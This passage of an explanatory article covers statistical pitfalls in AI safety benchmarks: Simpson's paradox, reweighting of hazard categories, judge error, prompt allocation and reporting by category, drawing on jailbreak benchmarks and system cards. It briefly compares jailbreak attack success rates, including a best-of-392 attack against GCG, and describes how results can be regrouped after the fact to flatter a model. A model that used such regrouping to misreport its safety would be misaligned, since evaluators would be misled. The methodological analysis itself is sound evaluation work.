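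Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities. The second is that the observed rates are valid measurements of those quantities. Rates over different distributions of goals can fail the first condition even if every answer is marked correctly. The conditions are not necessary, so a comparison that fails them is unsupported but may still be right. For example, if A had the lower rate in every category and the lower pooled rate, the pooled figures would rank the models correctly despite their different mixes.

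Even with the same mix of prompts, two success rates may not be comparable. In one study, researchers reported an 89% success rate for their new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established attack called GCG. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request and needed only one to succeed, which a scoring model selected. GCG generated one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures measured different things even though the requests were alike.

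Categories with the same name can also contain different goals. In the jailbreak study with 160 prompts, the adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the usage policies do not prohibit on any reasonable reading. For the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two.

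The rate effect in Kitagawa's formula reflects the models' behaviour only if the prompts within each category are comparable. Suppose most of model B's advice prompts were harmless questions whose answers the judge marked as violations, while model A's were serious. Part of B's 30% would then come from its prompts, but the formula would count all of it in the rate effect.

It also includes any difference in the errors the judge makes on the two models, which shared category weights would not correct. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models each fail on half of the prompts and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case in which judges often marked a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare for other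 models.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many such faults can't be repaired afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. A difference in category mix is among the easier faults to repair, because the correction needs only the category counts and rates.

### Which figure to trust

In a Simpson's paradox, the numbers alone are not enough to decide whether to use the pooled rates or the category rates. According to datascience4psych, the computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that the choice requires a causal model, even an informal one, of how the grouping relates to the things compared and to the outcome.

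Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015), in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, adapt one of Pearl's examples. Of 800 patients, half take a drug, and 50% of them recover, against 40% of the others. But recovery is less common with the drug among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). The drug looks better overall because three-quarters of the patients who take it are men, who recover more often with or without it. A patient's sex influences both treatment and recovery, and the drug can't change it, so the separate figures for men and women are the right ones to use, and by those figures the drug does harm.

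Now suppose the same numbers describe patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, and that chance alone decided who took the drug. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, it moves patients into the group that recovers more often. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would leave out that benefit, so the pooled figures would be right to show that the drug helps.

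The evaluator chooses the prompts in a benchmark, so Model A did not cause its test to contain 900 advice prompts, just as the drug did not cause a patient's sex. A comparison of how safely the models behave on the same requests should use the category rates or averages with shared weights, and A is safer on either measure.

The pooled rate is right when the question is about what actually happened. Fenton and colleagues give a simple case with two students. Fred has the higher average mark in both years of a course, 50 to 40 and then 70 to 62, but he took seven of his ten modules in the first year, while Jane took eight of hers in the second. Over all ten modules Jane averages 57.6 and Fred 56.0. A prize for the best average over all modules goes to Jane. (If the second-year modules were easier, Fred might still be the better student, but that is not what the prize rewards.)

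Total violations in live traffic are a similar case. Suppose the table for models A and B describes 1,000 real conversations on each of two services. Service A produced 181 harmful answers and service B produced 48. A regulator who wants to know which service gave users more harmful answers should use these totals without adjusting for the mix of requests, because users actually made those requests.

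If service A switched to model B and its users kept making the same requests, violations would rise from 181 to 272 (270 for advice and 2 for weapons). The regulator could not predict this increase from the totals, which show a lower incident rate for model B.

Users might not keep making the same requests. If service A gets so many requests for advice because its developer designed and marketed it as an adviser, its mix of requests is partly a result of the product, like blood pressure in the drug example. A fair assessment of the whole product should then include that mix, but an assessment of the underlying model should not.

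The pooled violation rate also doesn't measure total harm unless violations are about equally serious or have been weighted by severity. Service A had 180 advice violations and 1 weapons violation, while service B had 30 advice violations and 18 weapons violations. If a weapons violation does $s$ times as much harm as an advice violation, the total harm is $180 + s$ for A and $30 + 18s$ for B. B did more harm in total if $s$ is above about 8.8, and many people would put it far higher.

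Armstrong and Wattenberg add that the most useful response to a mix effect is sometimes to find out why the mix is changing. If a chatbot's incident rate rises because conversations about self-harm have doubled, correcting for the mix would accurately show that the model has not changed, but the company would still need to know about the extra conversations.

### Categories chosen after the results

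The option of dividing the data can also be abused. Percus and Percus (2018), in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*, prove that anyone can divide a comparison between two sides afterwards into two groups that each reverse the result. They note that this might be an effective, if not very legitimate, strategy in litigation.

A developer can create a crude Simpson's paradox by sorting answers into groups after seeing how they were marked. Suppose models C and D each give 100 answers, with 10 violations from C and 20 from D. D's developer then labels each answer "routine" or "sensitive". The routine group contains 91 of C's answers, including one violation, and 79 of D's, all harmless. The sensitive group contains C's other nine answers, all violations, and D's other 21, of which 20 are violations. D now has a lower violation rate than C in both groups, at 0%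 against 1.1% for routine answers and 95% against 100% for sensitive ones.

Percus and Percus also give a recipe that is less conspicuous. Choose a low rate $\lambda$ below both pooled rates and a high rate $\mu$ above both. Then place the following share of each side's answers in the low-rate group:

$$\text{share in the low-rate group} = \frac{\mu - \text{pooled rate}}{\mu - \lambda}$$

For pooled rates of 18.1% and 4.8%, setting $\lambda$ = 2% and $\mu$ = 30% gives shares of 42.5% and 90% for the 2% group. Both models then have a violation rate of 2% in one group and 30% in the other, so the whole 13.3-point gap is a mix effect. The two groups still need a plausible description. Applying Kitagawa's formula would also give a pure mix effect, because the formula takes the groups as given.

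Statistical significance is only a partial safeguard against Simpson's paradox. Suppose 90% of patients recover in hospital A and 80% in hospital B, with 1,000 patients in each. Percus and Percus calculate that deliberately dividing the patients into two groups to reverse the result could make B look better in both by almost 4.8 standard deviations, far beyond the usual threshold for significance. This is harder to do with small test sets, because the groups soon become too small to support any conclusion.

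People can also choose to pool results afterwards. Percus and Percus describe a drug company whose product, Xinlay, had failed to beat a placebo in either of two trials. The company proposed combining the trials, which would have put the drug ahead, but the regulator's panel refused.

Dividing the data too coarsely can also mislead an honest analyst. Fenton and colleagues construct a trial in which a drug does better overall and among both men and women. When they divide the patients by age as well, the drug does worse in all four groups. Dividing the prompts in a hazard category between, say, malicious and ordinary users could reveal a similar reversal. However finely the analyst divides the data, another variable could still change the answer, so Fenton and colleagues conclude that the analyst needs expert judgement about which variables matter.

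None of these reversals can occur if the evaluator tests both models on the same prompts, scores every answer, and groups the prompts rather than the answers, because each group then makes up the same share of both models' results. Reversals can occur if the grouping depends on the answers, as it did for C and D, and as it could when a judge assigns the hazard category after reading the answer. Fixing the category labels before any model answers, as AILuminate does, prevents this.

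## Reweighting the category rates

Reweighting replaces the implicit category weights with target weights that the evaluator chooses for stated reasons. Epidemiologists call this method direct standardisation, and survey statisticians use a closely related method called post-stratification. Using the same weights for both models removes the mix effect, but the choice of weights still affects the size of the gap between them and, if each does better in some categories, which one looks safer.

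### The procedure

The evaluator chooses a target weight $t_k$ for each hazard category, so that the weights add up to one, and applies them to the category rates:

$$\text{reweighted rate} = \sum_k t_k\, r_k$$

After reweighting, the number of prompts in a category affects only how precisely the evaluator knows the category's rate, not how much the category counts.

An evaluator who works with individual answers can get the same result by giving each answer in category $k$ the weight $t_k/n_k$ and adding the weights of the violations. With equal target weights in the toy benchmark, each of the 90 hate answers has a weight of 0.5/90, or about 0.0056, and each of the 10 self-harm answers has a weight of 0.05. The nine hate violations contribute 5 percentage points and the five self-harm violations contribute 25, which gives the equal-category average of 30%.

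Each answer has a weight of 0.01 in the pooled rate, so the correction cuts the weight of a hate answer almost in half and multiplies the weight of a self-harm answer by five. A large multiplier is a warning that the result depends heavily on a few answers.

The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the category rates. In the example with fraud, self-harm and weapons, model A wins if fraud has more than about 68% of the weight, so anyone who knows the rates can set the weights to make a preferred model win.

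### Three grounds for choosing weights

Categories are usually weighted equally, by frequency of use or by severity. To see how much the results can differ, suppose that 94% of the harmful requests on a service concern fraud, 5% self-harm and 1% weapons. Suppose also that a self-harm violation does five times as much harm as a fraud violation, and a weapons violation twenty times as much. These invented figures give the following weights and rates for models A and B.

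| Target | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt counts (no correction) | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Equality | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Frequency | 94% | 5% | 1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Severity | 3.8% | 19.2% | 76.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Frequency × severity | 67.6% | 18.0% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

When the weights include severity, the result is the harm the model did as a share of the harm it would have done by failing on every request, rather than the chance of a violation. Weighting by severity alone assumes that people make requests about all three hazards equally often, so the last row multiplies severity by frequency.

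Using **equal weights** means assuming that one more percentage point of failure matters equally in every category. It requires no outside data. The main objection is that the result depends on where the benchmark's designers drew the category boundaries. A defender can reply that the designers can publish fixed boundaries before any test, and readers can then merge categories and recalculate. This makes the choice easy to inspect, but it doesn't show that the categories are equally important.

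**Frequency weights** are appropriate when the evaluator wants to forecast how often users receive harmful answers and the prompts in each category resemble what those users ask. Calculating them requires a sample of real requests. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the category's share of real queries. For example, they combine Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024 with query shares from WildChat.

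| Category | Requests not refused | Share of queries | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is recalculated from the other two. Yu and colleagues print the equivalent of 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which are the products you get if you swap the two categories' query shares. With the shares in the correct rows, sexual content accounts for 85% of the total.

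Here the weights add up to about 7% instead of 100%, because the other 93% of queries fall outside these four categories and count as harmless. Dividing the weighted sum of the category rates by the total weight gives a non-refusal rate of 15.4% among harmful requests, compared with 10.4% if the categories have equal weights.

One objection to frequency weights is that the usage data are poor. Yu and colleagues accept this for WildChat, but reply that the categories differ so much in frequency that even rough data change how one should read the results. This reply is good for sexual content and self-harm, but weaker for categories with similar frequencies. It also doesn't address rare catastrophes, which get almost no weight when categories are weighted by frequency.

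Yu and colleagues add that their calibration preserves the ranking of models. It does so within a category, because every model's rate gets the same multiplier, but it can change the ranking by total over several categories, as models A and B show.

**Severity weights** depend on the assumption that someone can place different harms on one numerical scale. Each kind of violation needs a value, and the spacing of the values matters as much as their order. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert the levels of a clinical scale, 0 to 3, into weights, which became 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Under the original numbers, four failures at level 1 outweigh one failure at level 3, by 4 to 3. Under the experts' weights, the one level 3 failure counts two and a half times as much as the four level 1 failures combined.

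Every average depends on subjective values like these, since even an unweighted count treats all violations as equally bad. An evaluator can report how much a value would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the last row of the table for models A and B, which treats a weapons violation as 20 times as harmful as a fraud violation, B is ahead by a tenth of a point. B would fall behind if that ratio were less than about 16. A reader who has no firm view on where the ratio falls between 10 and 20 should treat the models as tied.

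Money can serve as a common scale for some harms, but a severity weight based on real data can still be badly wrong. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying a model's failure rate, the share of queries that are jailbreaks, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and a typical damages award. Their estimate is roughly $10,000, which they present only as an order of magnitude. They use a typical award of about $31,600, which is the mean on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary mean. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times higher.

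Comparing the models themselves also requires using the same frequency weights for both. In the trial on teenagers' mental health, the estimated burden of potential harm in suicide-attempt scenarios was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol as for claude-sonnet-5, although both models fell below the standard for a good response at the same rate, 12.5%. The gap comes from the estimated number of conversations, which is about 20 times as high for ChatGPT. Per conversation, the burden is about a third lower for gpt-5.6-sol. The 14-fold difference is useful to a public health agency deciding where to intervene first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two models.

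Sometimes the choice of weights makes little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives errors a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on whether they concern life safety, compliance or general matters. The errors were only slightly concentrated on the most serious items, so the weights moved the error rate by about 4%, although they could have moved it by about 17%.

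### Correcting the accuracy of a judge

MLCommons' v0.5 benchmark applied reweighting to its automatic judge instead of the models. Vidgen and colleagues had human raters check 660 flagged answers and 660 unflagged ones to find out how often the judge was right.

The raters agreed with the judge on 358 of the flagged answers (54.2%) and 572 of the unflagged ones (86.7%). Over the whole sample the judge was right 70.4% of the time. But the judge had flagged half of that sample, compared with 4.8% of all answers in the benchmark. Using the true shares as target weights gives

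$$0.048 \times 54.2\% + 0.952 \times 86.7\% \approx 85.1\%$$

Vidgen and colleagues print 85.6% for this sum. The discrepancy is small, and either figure is far from 70.4%.

The higher accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. The raters found that 88 of the 660 unflagged answers they checked (13.3%) were unsafe, and 95.2% of all answers were unflagged. If the sample is representative, about 15.3% of all answers were unsafe, roughly three times the share that the judge flagged. In that case, a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 84.7% of the time.

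In the balanced sample, the judge flagged 358 of the 446 answers that the raters considered unsafe, a detection rate of 80%. Applying the same weights to match the true shares lowers that rate to about 17%. The correction makes the judge look better on accuracy but much worse on detection.

These corrections do not restore the benchmark's mix of hazards. Restoring it would require the judge's accuracy for each hazard, which Vidgen and colleagues did not calculate because the sample was too small.

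### The same rates under two sets of weights

Results from a newer benchmark show how much the old v0.5 weights could distort a result. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards. They first sent the prompts without a jailbreak, which gave 192 baseline answers per hazard. The overall violation rate of 11.08% corresponds to 234 of the 2,112 baseline answers.

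Seven of the hazards also appeared in v0.5, where hate made up 63.2% of the prompts. The table shows the new baseline rates under both sets of weights.

| Hazard category | Violations in 192 answers | Baseline rate | Points added, equal weights | Points added, v0.5 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 2.53 | 11.20 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
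| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 2.01 | 0.59 |
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Seven hazards together | 112 | – | 8.33 | 13.28 |

The violation counts and both totals are calculated from the rates reported by Maple and colleagues. With the v0.5 weights, the total for the same 112 violations is almost 60% higher, and hate accounts for 84% of it.

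The old weights barely mattered for the reference rates in v0.5, where the hate rate was close to the average of the seven hazards. In the new data, the hate rate is more than twice the average. The correlation between weights and rates rises from 0.06 to 0.66, and the gap between the two totals grows from less than a tenth of a point to about five points. An evaluator therefore has to check the effect of the weights separately for each group of models.

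### The cost in precision

Reweighting usually makes a result less precise, because some answers count for more than others. To see by how much, treat the answers as independent. A rate $r_k$ measured on $n_k$ yes-or-no marks has a variance of $r_k(1-r_k)/n_k$. Multiplying the rate by $t_k$ multiplies its variance by $t_k^2$, and the variances of separate categories add up:

$$\text{variance of the reweighted rate} = \sum_k t_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}$$

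The standard error is the square root of this sum. A small category with a large target weight can dominate the sum because $t_k$ is squared and $n_k$ is in the denominator.

For model A in the fraud, self-harm and weapons example, the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.55 percentage points with the implicit weights. With equal weights it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{800} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100}\right)} \approx 1.29 \text{ points}$$

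A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted ones if all answers varied equally:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k^2/n_k} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}} \approx 424$$

Equal weights therefore reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 answers to about 424. That alone would multiply the variance by about 2.4, but A's variance grows by a factor of about 5.5. The rest of the increase comes from moving weight to self-harm and weapons, where A's rates are higher and a single answer is harder to predict.

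For model B the effective sample size is also 424, but the standard error falls only from 0.64 to 0.63 points. B fails most often on fraud, so equal weighting shifts weight towards hazards where its answers vary less. The effective sample size depends only on the weights and counts, so it is convenient for planning a test, but calculating the standard error also requires the category rates.

The models' pooled rates differ by 1.1 points, about 1.3 standard errors. With equal category weights, they differ by 3.3 points in the other direction, about 2.3 standard errors. The equal-weight comparison is less precise but more decisive, because reweighting increased the gap proportionally more than the standard error.

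Reweighting also increases the standard error when the counts are equal, as they are for the seven hazards of the Jailbreak Benchmark. The standard error is about 0.74 points with equal weights and 1.76 with the v0.5 weights, because the v0.5 weights make the total depend mostly on 192 answers about hate. Both figures are too low, since eight systems answered the same 24 prompts and their answers are not fully independent.

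### Setting prompt counts for precision

A designer who knows the target weights in advance can avoid much of this cost by choosing the prompt counts to suit them. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best allocation in 1934. In the notation used here, with $s_k = \sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$ for the standard deviation of a single answer in category $k$, it is

$$n_k \propto t_k\, s_k$$

A category should get more prompts if it has a large target weight or if its answers are hard to predict. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains this rule one answer at a time. An additional answer in category $k$ lowers the variance by $t_k^2 s_k^2 / [n_k(n_k+1)]$, so the designer should add each new prompt to the category where this reduction is largest. Repeating this step leads to Neyman's proportions.

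For an equal-category average, the two models call for quite different sets of 1,000 prompts.

| Allocation | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Standard error, A | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 800 | 100 | 100 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Nearly equal counts | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Best for A | 207 | 443 | 350 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Best for B | 476 | 306 | 218 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

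Most of the improvement for A comes from equal counts, and Neyman's allocation adds little. The best allocation for one model is also worse than equal counts for the other. A benchmark that tests many models and gives its categories equal target weights can therefore use equal prompt counts with little loss.

Neyman's rule also requires knowing the category rates, which are what the test is supposed to measure. A small pilot can estimate them, but it can fail badly when violations are rare. If the true violation rate for fraud is 2%, ten pilot prompts have an 82% chance of producing no violations. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign fraud no further prompts.

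Morikawa and colleagues found that such failures can increase the error by more than a factor of ten. Their method draws a plausible value for each category's variance at every step, so a category with few answers can still be sampled again and an early underestimate of its variance corrected. On a set of real online comments, the method reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier result that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

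The rule can also account for cost: Morikawa and colleagues divide category $k$'s share by $\sqrt{c_k}$, where $c_k$ is the cost of obtaining and marking one answer. A hazard whose answers need expert review at four times the usual price would get half as many prompts as it otherwise would, but its target weight would stay the same.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller model instead of a pilot to predict where the tested model's answers will vary. In their tests, which covered academic and visual questions but not safety, the method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget at the same precision. They added a large constant to every predicted standard deviation, which keeps the allocation close to proportional and limits the damage from bad predictions.

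Their proof that the estimate is unbiased matters more for safety benchmarks than the saving. It holds for any allocation that gives every group at least one answer, as long as the evaluator samples at random within each group and combines the group results with the intended weights. A designer can write 443 prompts about self-harm and 207 about fraud to improve precision, and still count the two hazards equally. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, also separates sampling from weighting. It gives every question the same weight but collects more answers to questions on which the model's performance varies more.

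### What reweighting cannot repair

A category without prompts has no rate to reweight. v0.5 listed 13 hazard categories but tested only seven. If all 13 had equal weights, the six untested hazards would make up 46% of the total weight. The average reference rate for the seven tested hazards was 1.09%, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.6% and 46.7%, depending on the unknown rates for the other six. Dropping the untested hazards and rescaling the other weights gives a single rate that covers only the seven tested hazards.

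An evaluator can also set a category's weight to zero and explain why. Maple and colleagues leave out specialized advice because MLCommons' standard requires only a disclaimer in that category, and someone trying to get around a model's safeguards has already decided to ignore disclaimers. Readers can disagree with that argument, which they couldn't do if the category were missing without explanation.

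Weights also can't make the prompts within a category representative. To choose 24 prompts per hazard, Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems. They kept prompts that at least two systems answered unsafely, ranked these by how many systems answered safely, and took the top 75 in each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the 75, preferring short and direct requests. This screening favours prompts on which a few systems fail and most do not, whether or not such prompts are typical of the hazard. Maple and colleagues say that the prompts are "not a random sample" of each hazard. The 17.71% for hate is therefore a rate for these 24 prompts, and changing the category's weight can't make it a rate for hateful requests in general.

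An evaluator with more information could also reweight within the category, for example by type of user or by topic. The same problem then arises in each smaller group, because its prompts must be representative of that group.

Reweighting the categories also doesn't correct the judge's errors. When Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, it marked 37.9% of acceptable answers as violations. That error rate can't apply to the baseline answers, because the judge marked only 11.08% of them as violations in total. The comparison used answers to jailbreak prompts, which are harder to judge. A correction would need the judge's error rates on the baseline answers, ideally for each hazard.

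### Averages in recent papers

Several 2026 papers deliberately use equal weights. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous knowledge that remains in models after safety training, averages eight hazard dimensions equally and also reports the estimate for each. *Yuvion VL* (2026), which presents a content moderation model, uses an equal-class average on the grounds that it is "more suitable than micro-averaged metrics" for unbalanced safety data.

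Like many papers on moderation, *Yuvion VL* averages F1 scores instead of violation rates. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real violations it finds. The equal-class average works as it does for violation rates, but the pooled score is calculated from the total correct alarms, false alarms and missed violations across classes.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOLICY*, face the same choice when weighting whole benchmarks. They test systems that detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents, using six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 records each, and define the overall score as the unweighted mean of the six benchmark scores. The largest benchmark, AgentHazard, has 36% of all records but a sixth of the weight. It contains only unsafe behaviour, so a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score on it. This is a good reason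 to limit its influence by weighting the benchmarks equally.

Weighting the six published scores by benchmark size instead of equally would raise RePolicy's average from 88.2 to 92.5 and keep it in first place, but would change the order lower in the ranking. The general-purpose model GLM-5.1 scores higher than the specialised detector AgentDoG-4B with equal weights (81.1 to 79.7) but lower with size-based weights (82.4 to 84.3), mostly because AgentDoG-4B does much better on AgentHazard.

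Other papers report both averages. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well detectors identify 15 categories of unsafe content. On data from familiar sources, the paper's best system has an equal-category average of 71.0 and a pooled score of 72.2. On data from two sources held out of training, its equal-category average is 30.4 and its pooled score is 53.0. The pooled score alone would hide how poorly the system does in some of the less common categories.

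Some of the other detectors also rank differently under the two averages on the held-out data. A simple router, which sends each conversation to one or more specialised detectors, beats the fine-tuned ShieldGemma-9B 26.2 to 24.5 on the equal-category average but trails it 37.8 to 44.3 on the pooled score.

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their company's attack detector. They combine 16 public datasets with 12,111 samples and plot both averages at every alarm threshold. They read a clear gap between the averages, in either direction, as a sign that the detector performs differently on the large datasets than on the small ones.

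## Reporting results by hazard category

Stratified reporting means publishing the results for each hazard category, with their counts, beside the overall violation rate or in place of it. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's category weights need these results to apply their own.

### What readers need to apply their own weights

Readers can calculate a total under any target weights from the category rates alone. They also need the counts to check the pooled rate and to tell whether a rate of 10% comes from ten answers or ten thousand.

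Suppose an evaluator tests model A again on the benchmark with 800 prompts about fraud, 100 about self-harm and 100 about weapons. The model gives 32 violations, as before, but this time a filter returns nothing for 20 of the weapons prompts, and the evaluator leaves those out. A stratified report could look like this:

| Hazard category | Prompts | Blank replies, excluded | Scored answers | Violations | Category rate | 95% interval | Weight in pooled rate |
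|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 0 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 1.2–3.2% | 81.6% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.5–17.4% | 10.2% |
| Weapons | 100 | 20 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 3.5–15.4% | 8.2% |

Below the table, the evaluator would give the pooled rate (3.3%) and the equal-category average (6.5%), and state which is the headline figure. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions that works even when violations are rare.

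A buyer who cares most about weapons can now put 50% of the weight there, 30% on self-harm and 20% on fraud, which gives a total of about 7.2%. The buyer can also check how much excluding the 20 blank replies affects the results. The weapons rate is 6% if they all count as safe and 26% if they all count as violations, so the equal-category average could be from 6.0% to 12.7%.

The intervals cover only chance variation and treat the answers as independent. Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores: the choice of prompts, randomness in the answers and errors by the judge. They consider the judge's errors the largest source, so a report should also give the judge's error rates, ideally for each category. If software made many prompts from a few hand-written sentences, as it did for v0.5, the report should state the number of sentences too.

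In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state whether their averages weight requests or categories equally, and whether a percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one harmful answer among several. They recommend keeping records that include the text and category of each request, its outcome, failed calls, and any output the judge could not interpret.

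Reporting the outcome for each request is more useful than a category table because readers can regroup the requests and compare two models prompt by prompt. Nguyen and colleagues print all 50 requests from their own experiments, so readers can see the mix of hazards. By a rough count, a dozen ask for help with hacking or malware, including three about breaking into government databases, and one concerns suicide.

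One drawback of publishing the prompts is that developers can then train their models on them. AILuminate keeps its official prompts hidden for this kind of reason. A benchmark with hidden prompts can still publish its category counts, exclusions and violations.

### What developers publish

AILuminate gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, all on the same five-step scale. Ghosh and colleagues intend the hazard grades for experts, since different uses of a system carry different hazards. For example, a company building a tutoring service can check the grades for sexual content and self-harm without first deciding how much defamation matters.

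Hazard grades can't replace violation rates because readers can't reweight grades. A "Good" covers violation rates from half to one and a half times the reference rate, and each hazard has its own reference rate, so the same grade can stand for very different violation rates in two hazards.

A system's hazard grades can appear to contradict its overall grade. For each hazard, the reference rate is the higher of the rates of two small open models, and the overall reference rate is the higher of their overall rates. Suppose one of these models fails on 2% of prompts in six hazards and 0.2% in the other six, and the other model does the reverse. The reference rate is then 2% in every hazard, but only 1.1% overall. A system that fails on 2% of prompts in every hazard matches the reference in all twelve, so it is graded "Good" in each. Its overall grade is "Fair", because its overall rate is 1.8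 times the reference.

The major AI companies' system cards vary in how much they break down results by hazard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For single requests without a system prompt, it gives one overall rate of harmless answers per model, which is 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The section has no table of results by policy area and no prompt counts.

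Anthropic explains that most of the gap comes from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. This is useful, but readers can't tell how much worse the new model is on illegal substances without knowing the area's weight. Since illegal substances account for most of the 1.67-point gap, they contribute at least 0.84 points. If the 16 areas have equal weights, the harmless rate for illegal substances must have fallen by at least 13 points. The minimum fall is about 4 points if that area holds 20% of the prompts, and about 28 points if it holds 3%.

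Readers can't work out the total count from the published margins of error either. The margins are ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and ±0.16 for Opus 5. If these were ordinary 95% intervals for independent answers, they would imply about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5.

Other parts of the card have more detail. Child safety has its own table, and charts show results by risk area for longer conversations. For influence operations, Anthropic reports that it used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. It also warns readers not to compare the conversation scores across categories because each risk area has its own grading rules, which is also a reason not to average them. A table by category can still show whether a new model does better than an old one in each area.

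OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down more of its results, reporting rates of safe answers by safety category and separately for six kinds of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and self-harm. A table of jailbreak test results covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, with 95% intervals. The text around the category tables does not give the number of prompts in each category.

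Even with the counts, readers could not use these rates to predict how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. OpenAI built the main tests around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the rates by how often people make each kind of request would greatly overstate the number of harmful answers.

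### How little a small category can show

A model that gives no violations in a category has a measured rate of 0%, but its true rate may be higher. With $n$ independent answers and no violations, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 30 answers, this is close to $3/n$.

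| Answers in the category, no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate | Benchmark with this many prompts per category |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | SORRY-Bench |
| 24 | 12% | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | AILuminate |

A model that fails on a quarter of such requests could therefore still get a perfect score on ten prompts. AILuminate's standard for "Excellent" is a violation rate of 0.1% or less. Its 1,000 prompts per hazard are too few to establish that a system meets this standard in a single hazard, which would take 2,995 answers without a violation.

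Anthropic reports that several models gave harmless answers to 100% of single requests about child safety, but gives no confidence interval. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% with 100 independent answers and 0.03% with 10,000, so readers need to know the number of answers to interpret the result.

Small categories also produce apparent differences where none exist. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests in each of 44 categories, and an evaluator tests it with ten prompts per category. On average, about 26 categories would show no failures, 14 would show a failure rate of 10%, and four would show 20% or more. A developer who took these results at face value would start by repairing those four, although the model's true failure rate is the same in all 44.

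The same thing happens when an evaluator compares two models. If the models are equally safe and the evaluator tests each category at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is up to 46% with 12 independent categories and 90% with 44. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories.

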